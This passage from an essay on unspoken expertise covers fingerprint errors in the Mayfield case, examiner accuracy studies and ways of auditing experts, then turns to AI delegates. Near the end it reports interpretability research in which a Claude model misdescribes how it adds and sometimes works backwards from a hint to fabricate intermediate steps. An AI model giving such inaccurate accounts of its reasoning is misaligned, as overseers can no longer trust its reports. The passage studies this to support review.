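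Unlike the French clinicians, fingerprint examiners did not usually claim a special feel for the work. CBDIAI's *ACE-V Methodology*, a web page from an examiners' association, says their conclusions are objective and that the basis for them is "not mere observations or intuition". Yet the FBI's files gave an outsider little to check. Before 2004 its examiners did not have to list the matching details or explain any differences, and the second examiner only had to write "verified" and sign and date the notes. Examiners therefore had the authority of a scientific procedure while keeping most of their judgment private.

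Examiners' doubts could also go unrecorded. When some FBI examiners could not decide whether a latent print matched a good exemplar, they went back and declared the latent print of "no value". Meagher said that the unit would not normally tell investigators about a possible suspect it could not exclude.

### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, concluded that the print belonged to one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

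On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without having asked why, FBI examiners said they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. He denied that the print was his. The court appointed an independent expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected, and on 19 May Moses agreed with the FBI that it was. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield after 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised, as DOJ OIG recounts in a follow-up review.

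DOJ OIG's investigation of the mistake found that Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were unusually alike. FBI examiners had used the same ten points in the latent print to identify first Mayfield and then Daoud. Moses later explained that he had "never personally seen" or read about two people's prints that shared even eight points. This was probably true, but the computer had searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest resemblance. An examiner who mostly compares prints from ordinary suspects would rarely see such a close lookalike, so Moses's experience, though real, had not prepared him for this case.

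The examiners had also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. DOJ OIG found that five of the 15 matching points they marked corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger and were blurred or ambiguous in the latent print. Green had marked seven features for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print, and none of the five was among them. FBI policy did not require examiners to write down what they saw first, but Green's markings for the search happened to provide a partial record.

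The upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's at all. The examiners decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap between it and the rest of the print. They also had an explanation for every other difference. Each explanation was plausible, as were the Bristol surgeons' explanations for their bad years, but the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General thought that together they required too many rationalisations.

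The DOJ OIG partly supported the FBI's objection to requiring a fixed number of matching points. The examiners believed they had found 15, so the 12-point minimum that many advocates of counting wanted would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The OIG blamed the failure to reconsider after the Spanish result mainly on the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners. By then, the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

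The second examiner declined an interview and had left no record of his reasoning. The DOJ OIG found no compelling evidence that knowing about the first match had biased him, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure from FBI colleagues, made the same mistake. But Moses also knew what the FBI had concluded, so we can't tell from his agreement what he would have decided from the prints alone.

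### Pressure from a judge and two scientific committees

In *United States v. Llera Plaza* (2002), two years before Mayfield's arrest, Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, barred fingerprint experts from making their central claim to the jury, that two prints matched to the exclusion of everybody else. He then agreed to reconsider, heard testimony from Meagher and reversed himself, accepting fingerprint comparison as specialised knowledge. Nearly every other court before 2017 rejected such challenges. Judges were used to fingerprint testimony, but their long acceptance of it was little evidence that it was accurate, because a court seldom learns who left a disputed print.

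In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reported that no forensic comparison method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It found fingerprint examiners' method too "broadly stated" to count as validated and noted that examiners made subjective judgments throughout.

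In 2015 President Obama asked his science advisers, PCAST, what more the government could do, and they answered with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). According to the National Academies' manual, the report argues that a method consisting mainly of an examiner's judgment can be meaningfully validated only by testing examiners on samples whose source the tester knows. The National District Attorneys Association replied that methods based on experience rather than science did not need such studies. PCAST answered that none of its critics had proposed another way to establish accuracy. Reliance on experience in fact makes the studies more necessary, because a court needs to know more about an examiner's results when the examiner can explain less.

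### Experts against novices

Jason Tangen, Matthew Thompson and Duncan McCarthy ran one of the first such tests in 2011. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) describes the test. Qualified Australian examiners and untrained people compared pairs of prints. The researchers knew that some pairs came from the same finger, and the others were close lookalikes from a national database. The experts were far more accurate than the novices, and when they made mistakes they tended to miss a true match rather than declare a false one.

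*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports a later experiment with a similar result. Novices wrongly declared a match for 24.6 per cent of non-matching pairs, while experts never did. Experts missed 14.2 per cent of true matches, and novices 34.2 per cent. The researchers had also hidden a gorilla in one fingerprint, and experts were less likely than novices to notice it, although they looked at the print for longer.

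Part of this skill is too quick for step-by-step analysis. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, experts still outperformed novices when they saw the prints for only 400 milliseconds. Experts also did well when Thompson and Tangen covered the prints with visual noise in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching* (2014). Thompson and colleagues think experts rapidly compare new prints with the many they remember. Courtroom testimony about careful, scientific analysis therefore left out much of what made examiners good. This doesn't mean examiners should decide real cases at a glance, since the experts in the gorilla experiment spent an average of 108 seconds on the print in question.

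More experience did not always bring more skill. Thompson and colleagues report that trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience did about as well as experts with 17.5. New trainees, with up to six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling similar prints apart. They were only more reluctant to declare a match, which a supervisor worried mainly about false matches might mistake for expertise.

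### How often examiners are wrong

The first large study came from the FBI and its contractor Noblis. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. In 520 of the 744, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult non-matching pairs found by searching the prints of more than 58 million people.

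Examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of about 0.1 per cent, and five examiners made all six. PCAST left out inconclusive answers because it thought they should not lower the error rate. It got 0.17 per cent, or one in 604, and calculated that the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 306. Missed matches were much more common, at 7.5 per cent, and 85 per cent of the examiners made at least one. Yet 65 per cent of participants had said they were not aware of having wrongly excluded anyone since their training.

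This is presumably because a missed match rarely comes to light. The examiners had a median of ten years' experience, but the more experienced ones were not significantly better at recognising true matches or avoiding missed ones. False matches were too rare for the researchers to measure each examiner's rate. Examiners also varied in their personal thresholds for reaching a conclusion. On pairs from the same finger, one examiner reached a definite conclusion 15 per cent of the time and another 64 per cent, although chance and the particular pairs each received explain some of the difference.

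No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all six. But the Mayfield case shows that several examiners can mistake the same unusual lookalike for a match. Examiners also tended to miss the same matches. If two examiners' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same match about 0.56 per cent of the time (0.075 × 0.075). Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher rate, 0.85 per cent, because examiners miss some matches more often than others.

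Other tests found higher error rates. The *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, the only other study that met PCAST's standards, found false matches in 4.2 per cent of definite answers. If 35 possible clerical errors are left out, the rate falls to 0.7 per cent. PCAST thought it improper to remove them after the fact, and a clerical error in a real case could also put the wrong person in prison. In a proficiency test, 125 fingerprint agencies had false-match rates of 15.9 and 28.1 per cent on two especially similar pairs of prints. Those pairs posed a problem similar to the one that misled the FBI, though they were not representative of casework.

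The FBI has since replaced its database with a more powerful one, which might find even closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on prints from the new system. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs without knowing the proportion. Examiners declared a false match in 0.2 per cent of their responses to non-matching pairs. They correctly identified 62.6 per cent of the matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent. One participant made most of the false matches, and no two examiners made the same one.

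The researchers found no evidence that false matches had become more common. Their percentages include prints that examiners called inconclusive or useless, so they are not directly comparable with PCAST's figure. Counting only definite answers gives a rate of about 0.3 per cent, but one person made most of the errors, so the difference from 0.17 per cent may mean little.

A rate of 0.2 per cent also does not mean that 99.8 per cent of declared matches are right. That depends on how many of the pairs an examiner sees are true matches. If the share is *p*, and examiners identify 62.6 per cent of true matches and 0.2 per cent of the rest, the chance that a declared match is right is 0.626*p* ÷ (0.626*p* + 0.002(1 − *p*)):

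| Share of pairs that truly match | Chance that a declared match is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% |

If a computer lists 20 candidates for each search and always includes the right person, one pair in 20 is a true match. If it includes the right person in a fifth of searches, one pair in 100 is. Real casework should be safer than the last row suggests, because many candidates are easy to exclude and a second examiner checks each match. But the calculation shows why a match from a database search needs more caution than a match with a suspect detectives found by other means. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner for the US Postal Inspection Service, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He told DOJ OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 of them, and that all but one came from computer searches.

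### Second thoughts and misleading context

Examiners do not always reach the same decision when they see the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 of the original participants re-examine 25 pairs of prints about seven months later, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their matches and 90.1 per cent of their exclusions, but only 69 per cent of their matches in comparisons they had rated difficult.

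Most of the changes were to or from an inconclusive answer, and none of the four false matches retested recurred. Examiners therefore seem to waver mainly about whether they have seen enough to decide, which is what we would expect if they had no fixed threshold. This inconsistency is fairly harmless in research, but it could determine whether a suspect faces trial.

Ulery and colleagues designed their test to keep out information about the case. In work published in 2011, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues found that examiners reached significantly different conclusions about the same prints depending on whether they had been exposed to irrelevant information about the case. The low error rates from controlled tests may therefore not apply to an examiner who knows, for example, that the suspect has confessed.

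*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* explains why it is a problem for examiners to take other evidence of guilt into account, even if they reason that it makes a match more likely. Examiners tend to learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. If that account lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match and nobody knows, the jury may also count the same evidence twice, once on its own and once as part of the fingerprint match.

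### The same claim from forensic dentists

Fingerprint examiners have a skill that novices lack and that even the examiners can't fully explain, but they were wrong to claim certainty. Researchers used blind tests to show that the skill was real and the claim of certainty was wrong, without requiring examiners to explain their decisions.

Forensic dentists also cited their credentials and experience in court to support the claim that they could identify a person from a bite mark in a victim's skin. They have often contradicted one another in court about who made a mark, or whether the wound was a bite at all. PCAST found that the evidence did not establish that bite-mark comparison was valid, but it accepted fingerprint comparison as valid despite a "substantial" rate of false matches.

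Judges had eagerly admitted both fingerprint and bite-mark evidence. Their acceptance of bite marks seems to have reduced the number of forensic dentists who doubted their own field, though a significant minority remained sceptical. A dentist may have been as sincere as any fingerprint examiner, and a jury that heard only about training and experience would have had little reason to trust one more than the other. Bite-mark evidence now seems to be gradually becoming less common in court, but people convicted partly on it are still challenging their convictions.

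### What American courts now require

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 allows a witness to qualify as an expert through experience alone, but the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from a reliable method that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether it has been peer reviewed, what standards govern its use, and whether other scientists accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the reliability requirement to technical skills, so an examiner cannot avoid it by calling fingerprint comparison a craft.

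Some judges had left doubts about an expert's qualifications or use of a method for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made explicit that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The official note says that forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

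The Justice Department no longer lets its own examiners claim that fingerprint comparison is infallible or has a zero error rate. They also may not cite the number of examinations they have done as evidence of their accuracy. But they can still testify to a "source identification", and the department's policies do not bind witnesses from state and local laboratories.

Softer wording may not help much. In 2017 the American Association for the Advancement of Science suggested that examiners admit they cannot tell how many other people might have similar ridges, and that they could then add that the similarity was "far greater than I have ever seen in non-matched comparisons". Moses could honestly have said something like this about Mayfield. In an experiment on firearms evidence, more modest phrasing by the expert did not change mock jurors' conclusions.

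PCAST wanted jurors to hear the error rates, including that false matches could be as common as one in 306 in one study and one in 18 in the other. It also wanted examiners to disclose whether they had written down the features of the latent print before seeing the suspect's, and what else they knew about the case. An examiner can disclose both without being able to explain why two prints look alike.

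## How to tell real unspoken skill from strategic opacity

When an expert appeals to training and experience, as fingerprint examiners and forensic dentists did, a reviewer can ask six questions about the claim, starting with the easiest to answer. Most do not require the expert to explain any decisions.

### Could anyone have learned the skill?

Gary Klein spent years studying fire commanders and admired their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their evidence. Their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with whatever the expert is judging, even if nobody can name them. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those cues through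 long practice and quick, clear feedback.

A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn to recognise it. Share prices are harder to predict, because if investors could foresee a rise from public information, they would already have bought and pushed the price up. Long-range political forecasting seems to be just as hard. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

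Many jobs meet the conditions only in part. New York police officers learned at once whether a frisk had found a weapon, but nothing about the armed people they let walk by. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the expert's own actions help produce the result that seems to confirm the judgment.

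This question can expose a weak claim before anyone pays for a test, but it cannot confirm that a claim is sound. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but still gave too much weight to their appearance. The answer may also differ between tasks within one job. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people had performed well or badly when researchers checked. Livestock judges and insurance analysts were on the good list, court judges and psychiatrists were on the bad one, and nurses, doctors and auditors were on both. An auditor may be skilled at checking what customers owe a company but much less so at spotting fraud, so the reviewer needs to ask about each task separately.

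An expert's confidence should not count as proof of skill. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak facts that repeat one another can make an expert very confident.

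### Does the expert beat beginners and a simple rule?

A blind test should compare the expert with beginners and with a simple written rule. Comparing the expert with beginners shows whether experience has added anything, and comparing the expert with the rule shows whether unspoken judgment adds anything to what people can write down. An expert may beat the beginners and lose to the rule, in which case the skill is real but is a poor reason for refusing to use the rule.

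Goldberg (1970) ran an unusual contest of this kind in *Man Versus Model of Man*. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients to rate how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians traditionally believed that the difference lay in complicated patterns across the 11 scores, which simply adding them up would miss.

Goldberg built a crude model of each psychologist's judgment by weighting the 11 scores to reproduce that person's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' diagnoses, so each model reflected only the psychologist's rating habits. Yet 25 of the 29 models matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists did. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

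The margins were small. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical copy 0.31. The best psychologist scored 0.39, and a formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others scored 0.44.

Goldberg's equations help to show where the psychologists lost ground. In words, they come to this:

psychologist's accuracy = (copy's accuracy × how closely the psychologist followed the copy) + value of the departures from it

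With the average figures, that is (0.31 × 0.77) + 0.046, or about 0.28. The psychologists showed a little real insight when they departed from their usual weighting, and the 0.046 is the nearest thing in the study to a measure of that unspoken skill. But following the weighting imperfectly also lowered the total by about 0.07, presumably because many of the departures came from boredom, tiredness and other distractions.

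The contest was narrow because the psychologists saw only a sheet of scores, so any who were skilled at talking to patients could not use that skill. In a later and much broader review, published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgments with a formula or some other mechanical method. Kahneman and Klein report that the mechanical method did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

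These results are less damning than they look, because most of the tasks had weak or confusing cues and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein think people usually find a strong cue if they get enough practice and prompt feedback. A formula does better with weak cues because it can detect them in a large set of records and then uses them the same way every time. In a 2008 review, Karelaia and Hogarth also attributed much of the formulas' advantage to consistency.

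Even a very crude rule can predict better than expert judgment. In an example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an equal weighting of students' test scores, grades and an index of selectivity correlated 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students, while the admissions committee's judgment correlated 0.19. Part of that gap may be misleading, since professors could presumably rate only admitted students, whom the committee had already used its judgment to choose.

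Sometimes no good rule is available, because a rule needs a measurable result, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. An expert who says that a case is unlike any earlier one may therefore have a good reason to set the rule aside. The reviewer can check such departures against results, as with doctors' hunches. The test cases also have to resemble the real work, since error rates in the fingerprint studies rose sharply when the prints were close lookalikes.

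### Is the expert consistent?

In some jobs, such as prison sentencing, nobody knows the right answers. A reviewer can still show an expert the same cases twice, some time apart, and compare the answers.

*Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposes measuring expertise with the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, based on the idea that an expert must treat different cases differently and similar cases alike. The ratio is the variation in an expert's ratings across cases, divided by the variation when the expert rates the same case again.

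Suppose three doctors each rate four patients twice, on a scale from 1 (well) to 10 (gravely ill):

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, the least ill | 2, 3 | 2, 6 | 8, 9 |
| Patient 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 3 | 6, 7 |
| Patient 3 | 6, 7 | 4, 8 | 4, 5 |
| Patient 4, the most ill | 8, 9 | 9, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Variation across patients | 13.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Variation on repeats | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
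| Ratio | 26.7 | 0.4 | 26.7 |

Doctor A's average ratings for the four patients are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from the overall average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The reviewer doubles this, because each patient's average rests on two ratings, and divides by three, one fewer than the number of patients, to get 13.3. For the repeats, the reviewer squares the difference between each patient's two ratings and halves it. This gives 0.5 for every patient, so the average is also 0.5. Dividing 13.3 by 0.5 gives 26.7.

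Doctor B's two ratings of the same patient are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong. Doctor C gets the same excellent ratio as Doctor A but ranks the patients in exactly the reverse order. The calculation doesn't use the patients' true condition, so a doctor who judged illness by height could also score well. The novice chick sexers likewise relied consistently on a sign that often misled them.

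The evidence for the ratio is mixed. *Empirical assessment of expertise* describes two studies in which the ratio distinguished experts from other people. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and flying experience was unrelated to the ratio. Perhaps the geography students could consistently rate worse weather as more dangerous without knowing how to fly through it.

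A low ratio is therefore more informative than a high one, provided the cases really differ. The reviewer also has to wait long enough for experts to forget their first answers, as the researchers who retested fingerprint examiners did.

### Can pupils learn it, and can interviewers draw it out?

Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not describe how. Kahneman and Klein recount how the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses about particular incidents instead of general rules, and identified a range of cues from their answers. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital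 and wrote a training programme for new staff. If everyone had accepted that the nurses' knowledge could not be put into words, each new nurse would have had to learn the cues by caring for sick babies.

Psychologists call this structured interviewing cognitive task analysis. It can show that experts who say they can't explain a skill have mostly never been asked the right questions. But people are often mistaken about why they made a decision, so an interviewer may come away with a plausible list of cues that the expert doesn't use. The remedy is to teach the list to beginners and test them blind, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with their instruction sheet on sexing chicks. If the interview produces nothing, the reviewer learns little, because the skill may be physical or the interviewer may be bad at the job.

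An apprenticeship can provide similar evidence over a longer period. If pupils do much better in a blind test after working under an expert, the expert probably has something to pass on, even if neither they nor the expert can describe it. The expert's opinion of the pupils is weaker evidence, because the pupils may only have learned to agree with the expert.

Pupils may also learn how to get ahead in an occupation without getting better at its work. Nielsen describes experiments in which Wagner and Sternberg tested managers and academic psychologists for tacit knowledge, which they took to include managing one's career, improving one's reputation and selling projects to one's superiors. Experienced people did better than newcomers. Knowing how to get ahead is useful and seldom taught openly, but it should not excuse anybody from review.

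An expert can blame a pupil's failure on the lack of a gift. Nielsen quotes an exchange in which the Dutch chess champion Jan Donner said that women had never reached the highest levels of the game because they "lack intuition". This kind of explanation can protect a claim from any result, since it fits every pupil who fails. But peers can check skill in chess. Other grandmasters could not always find the moves that Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov saw, but according to Kahneman and Klein they could recognise that a move was good once somebody led them through it. A reviewer can ask whether an expert's colleagues can also recognise a good judgement once somebody explains it to them.

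### Who gets an explanation?

An expert who truly cannot explain a judgment cannot explain it to anyone, so a reviewer can compare what the expert tells an auditor with what the expert tells pupils, clients and courts. FBI fingerprint examiners, for instance, once sounded much more scientific in court than in their case notes. Professions have some reason to give different audiences different accounts. Nielsen argues that newer professions justify themselves by claiming to apply scientific theories and methods, and that talk of tacit knowledge lets them keep this claim while making room for members' own experience.

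Experts may have innocent reasons for explaining more to some people than to others. A pupil can look at the patient while the doctor talks, but an auditor usually has only the notes. Nguyen adds that a reason may have little force for people who lack a group's shared experiences. In Nguyen's example, a university hired LGBTQ+ staff to run a support programme for LGBTQ+ students, and the staff wanted to set up spaces that only those students could use. The administrators understood the argument but gave it much less weight than people who had lived with harassment did. Although the staff had hidden nothing, they would have found it easier to explain themselves to one another.

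It is therefore most useful to compare what an expert tells listeners with equal knowledge but different powers. Suppose a surgeon discusses a difficult case freely with a friend at another hospital, then tells an equally qualified inspector that nobody could put the decision into words. The surgeon cannot claim that the inspector lacks the training to understand. The excuse is weaker still if the surgeon has already explained the decision to the patient, who has no medical training.

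Even a clear difference of this kind is evidence about candour and only weak evidence about skill. The surgeon may be excellent but afraid of a lawsuit. The hospital might then learn more from the case by promising not to use the surgeon's explanation in disciplinary proceedings than by demanding it more firmly.

### Will the expert accept outcome review instead?

The reviewer can offer to count the expert's results instead of asking for reasons. Whether the expert accepts is evidence of whether the skill is real, but a refusal is weaker evidence if people with real skill would often refuse too.

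Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of the experts who appeal to ineffable expertise are genuine, meaning they have the skill and really cannot explain it. The other 30 per cent are strategic and want to avoid being found out. When the reviewer offers a fair test, 20 per cent of the genuine experts refuse it, perhaps because they are proud or busy, and 70 per cent of the strategic ones refuse.

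Out of 1,000 experts, 140 genuine ones (20 per cent of 700) and 210 strategic ones (70 per cent of 300) will refuse the test. The chance that an expert who refuses is genuine is therefore 140 ÷ 350, or 40 per cent, down from 70 per cent before the offer. Refusal should make the reviewer much more suspicious, but not certain that the expert is strategic. Among those who accept, 560 are genuine and 90 are strategic, so an expert who accepts has an 86 per cent chance of being genuine.

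The result changes if genuine experts have better reasons to refuse:

| Test on offer | Genuine experts who refuse | Strategic experts who refuse | Chance that a refuser is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair test | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| A poor measure of the skill | 50% | 70% | 63% |
| A test whose results people are likely to misuse | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, both kinds of expert refuse equally often, so the reviewer learns nothing from a refusal. A poor test can even make a refusal evidence of real skill. If only 40 per cent of the strategic experts refused, because the others thought they might pass by luck, 74 per cent of refusers would be genuine, a higher share than before the offer.

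The reviewer has to offer a decent test before drawing conclusions from a refusal. It helps to let the experts comment on the cases and to agree beforehand on who will see the results and how they may use them. If an expert still refuses, the reviewer can ask for a better proposal. Surgeons, for example, could ask for risk adjustment. An expert who rejects every possible test gives the reviewer much more reason for doubt than one who rejects a particular test.

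These numbers leave out people who sincerely believe in a skill they lack. Such people have no reason to refuse a test, and the young Kahneman would probably have welcomed one that checked his officer assessments. Agreeing to be tested is therefore a sign of good faith, but skill has to be judged from the result.

### What the critics of audit would say

Nguyen's worry that experts will stop using any skill they cannot justify to outsiders is the most serious objection to asking them for reasons. It is a strong argument against requiring experts to explain every decision. It applies much less to an occasional interview like the one with the nurses, who could go on using their judgment at work. It barely applies to blind tests or repeated ratings, because experts can reach their answers however they like. Nguyen accepts that checking results usually intrudes less on experts than checking their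 reasoning.

Nguyen raises a different objection to blind tests and outcome review, which is that outsiders may choose the wrong test. Telling red wine from white, for example, is a poor test of expertise because some whites are rich and heavy and some reds are light and crisp. Yet popular reports claimed that wine experts were frauds because they had failed this test, when the people tested were students of wine science, not professional tasters. Outsiders can also choose the wrong results to measure. The US State Department rates other countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so it will do worse on this measure.

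Reviewers can ask experts to help design the test, but Nguyen points out that the public then has to trust those experts. Regulators, for example, may go easy on an industry that could later employ them. Dividing the work would reduce this risk. Practitioners could choose realistic cases, while an outsider kept the answers and scored the test. In fields such as art, where only experts can recognise a good result, there would be little an outsider could score, and the reviewer would have to rely more on consistency and on what pupils can learn.

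Nguyen also gives a reason to be careful with the refusal calculation. Political opponents have used published data on climate change and the effects of tobacco to harass the scientists who produced them. An honest scientist in such a field may well refuse to release more data, and a reviewer who treated that refusal as a sign of guilt would be using the top row of the table when the bottom row applied.

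Nguyen's essay develops an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures. O'Neill warned that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth, and that employers may write bland, useless references. This weakens interviews and comparisons between audiences, since both depend on what experts are willing to say. New York's stop forms had the same weakness. But O'Neill does not reject audit. In another lecture, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she argues that accountability should help people place and refuse trust intelligently, and that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are "not worth having". The consistency ratio is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because Doctor C would have passed on that measure alone.

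The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often inspect an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. Such reshaping is mainly a problem when tests become routine. A fingerprint laboratory that knows when its annual blind test will arrive can give it to the best examiner and check the answers three times. Reviewers can prevent much of this by hiding test cases in the ordinary workload. They can do that with fingerprints and X-rays, but surgery requires real patients, so reviewers of surgeons still have to wait for the results of real operations.

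## AI systems that act for people and cannot fully explain themselves

Reviewers can give an AI delegate, a system that decides or acts on behalf of a person or institution, thousands of practice cases in a day, while to review a surgeon they have to wait for real operations. This makes some tests much easier to run on AI delegates, but it does not make the systems' own explanations any easier to believe.

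### Why the grounds may be missing

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. Engineers choose the training material and decide what to reward, but nobody writes down the rules that result. A system may therefore be unable to report its own method accurately. Its training may also have rewarded it for leaving things out, for example if the graders preferred a tidy explanation to a true one. In other cases the owner could explain a good deal about the system but keeps that information secret.

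*State v. Loomis* (2016) is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a sentencing tool whose owner kept its method a trade secret. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The state's supreme court could not verify the method but still let judges consult the scores, provided that they received written warnings and did not let a score determine the sentence. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if its owner had disclosed it. Outsiders tested its results anyway and found it only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. The secrecy therefore did not prevent a review of outcomes, but a defendant still could not dispute how the tool had arrived at a particular score.

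A company can easily present its own secrecy as a limit of the technology. A lender that uses a neural network knows what instructions it gave the system, which version it was running and how that version did in tests. It could publish all of this even if nobody can fully explain why the system turned down a particular loan. Victorian actuaries could not fully justify their choice of interest rate either, but under "freedom with publicity" they had to disclose the rate they used.

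### Two routes to a sum

An AI system can have a real skill and describe it wrongly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one of the company's Claude language models adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One estimates the answer at about 92. Another works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

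Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide. If so, it had acquired two separate skills, and practice at one did not make the other more accurate, so the model was not hiding anything. An auditor who asked only for an explanation would probably have been satisfied, because the schoolbook method is correct and gives 95.

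Researchers can check an AI system's explanation against its internal activity, which nobody could do with a chick sexer's. In one experiment, they asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity that represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step than a written explanation would be.

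The same methods revealed a worse kind of explanation. When the researchers gave the model a cosine too hard for it to calculate and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The FBI's examiners had also worked backwards when they found details in a blurred print that they had already seen in Brandon Mayfield's.

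Even on a short prompt, this kind of inspection captures only a fraction of the computation, and the researchers needed a few hours to understand how the model handled a few dozen words. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also much less capable than the models companies now use as delegates, which may work through thousands of words before they act.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

An AI system's skill may be partly teachable even if the system cannot describe it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach top chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength solely by playing against itself.

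AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers *z*, along the line of play it preferred and along lines it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights *v* that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

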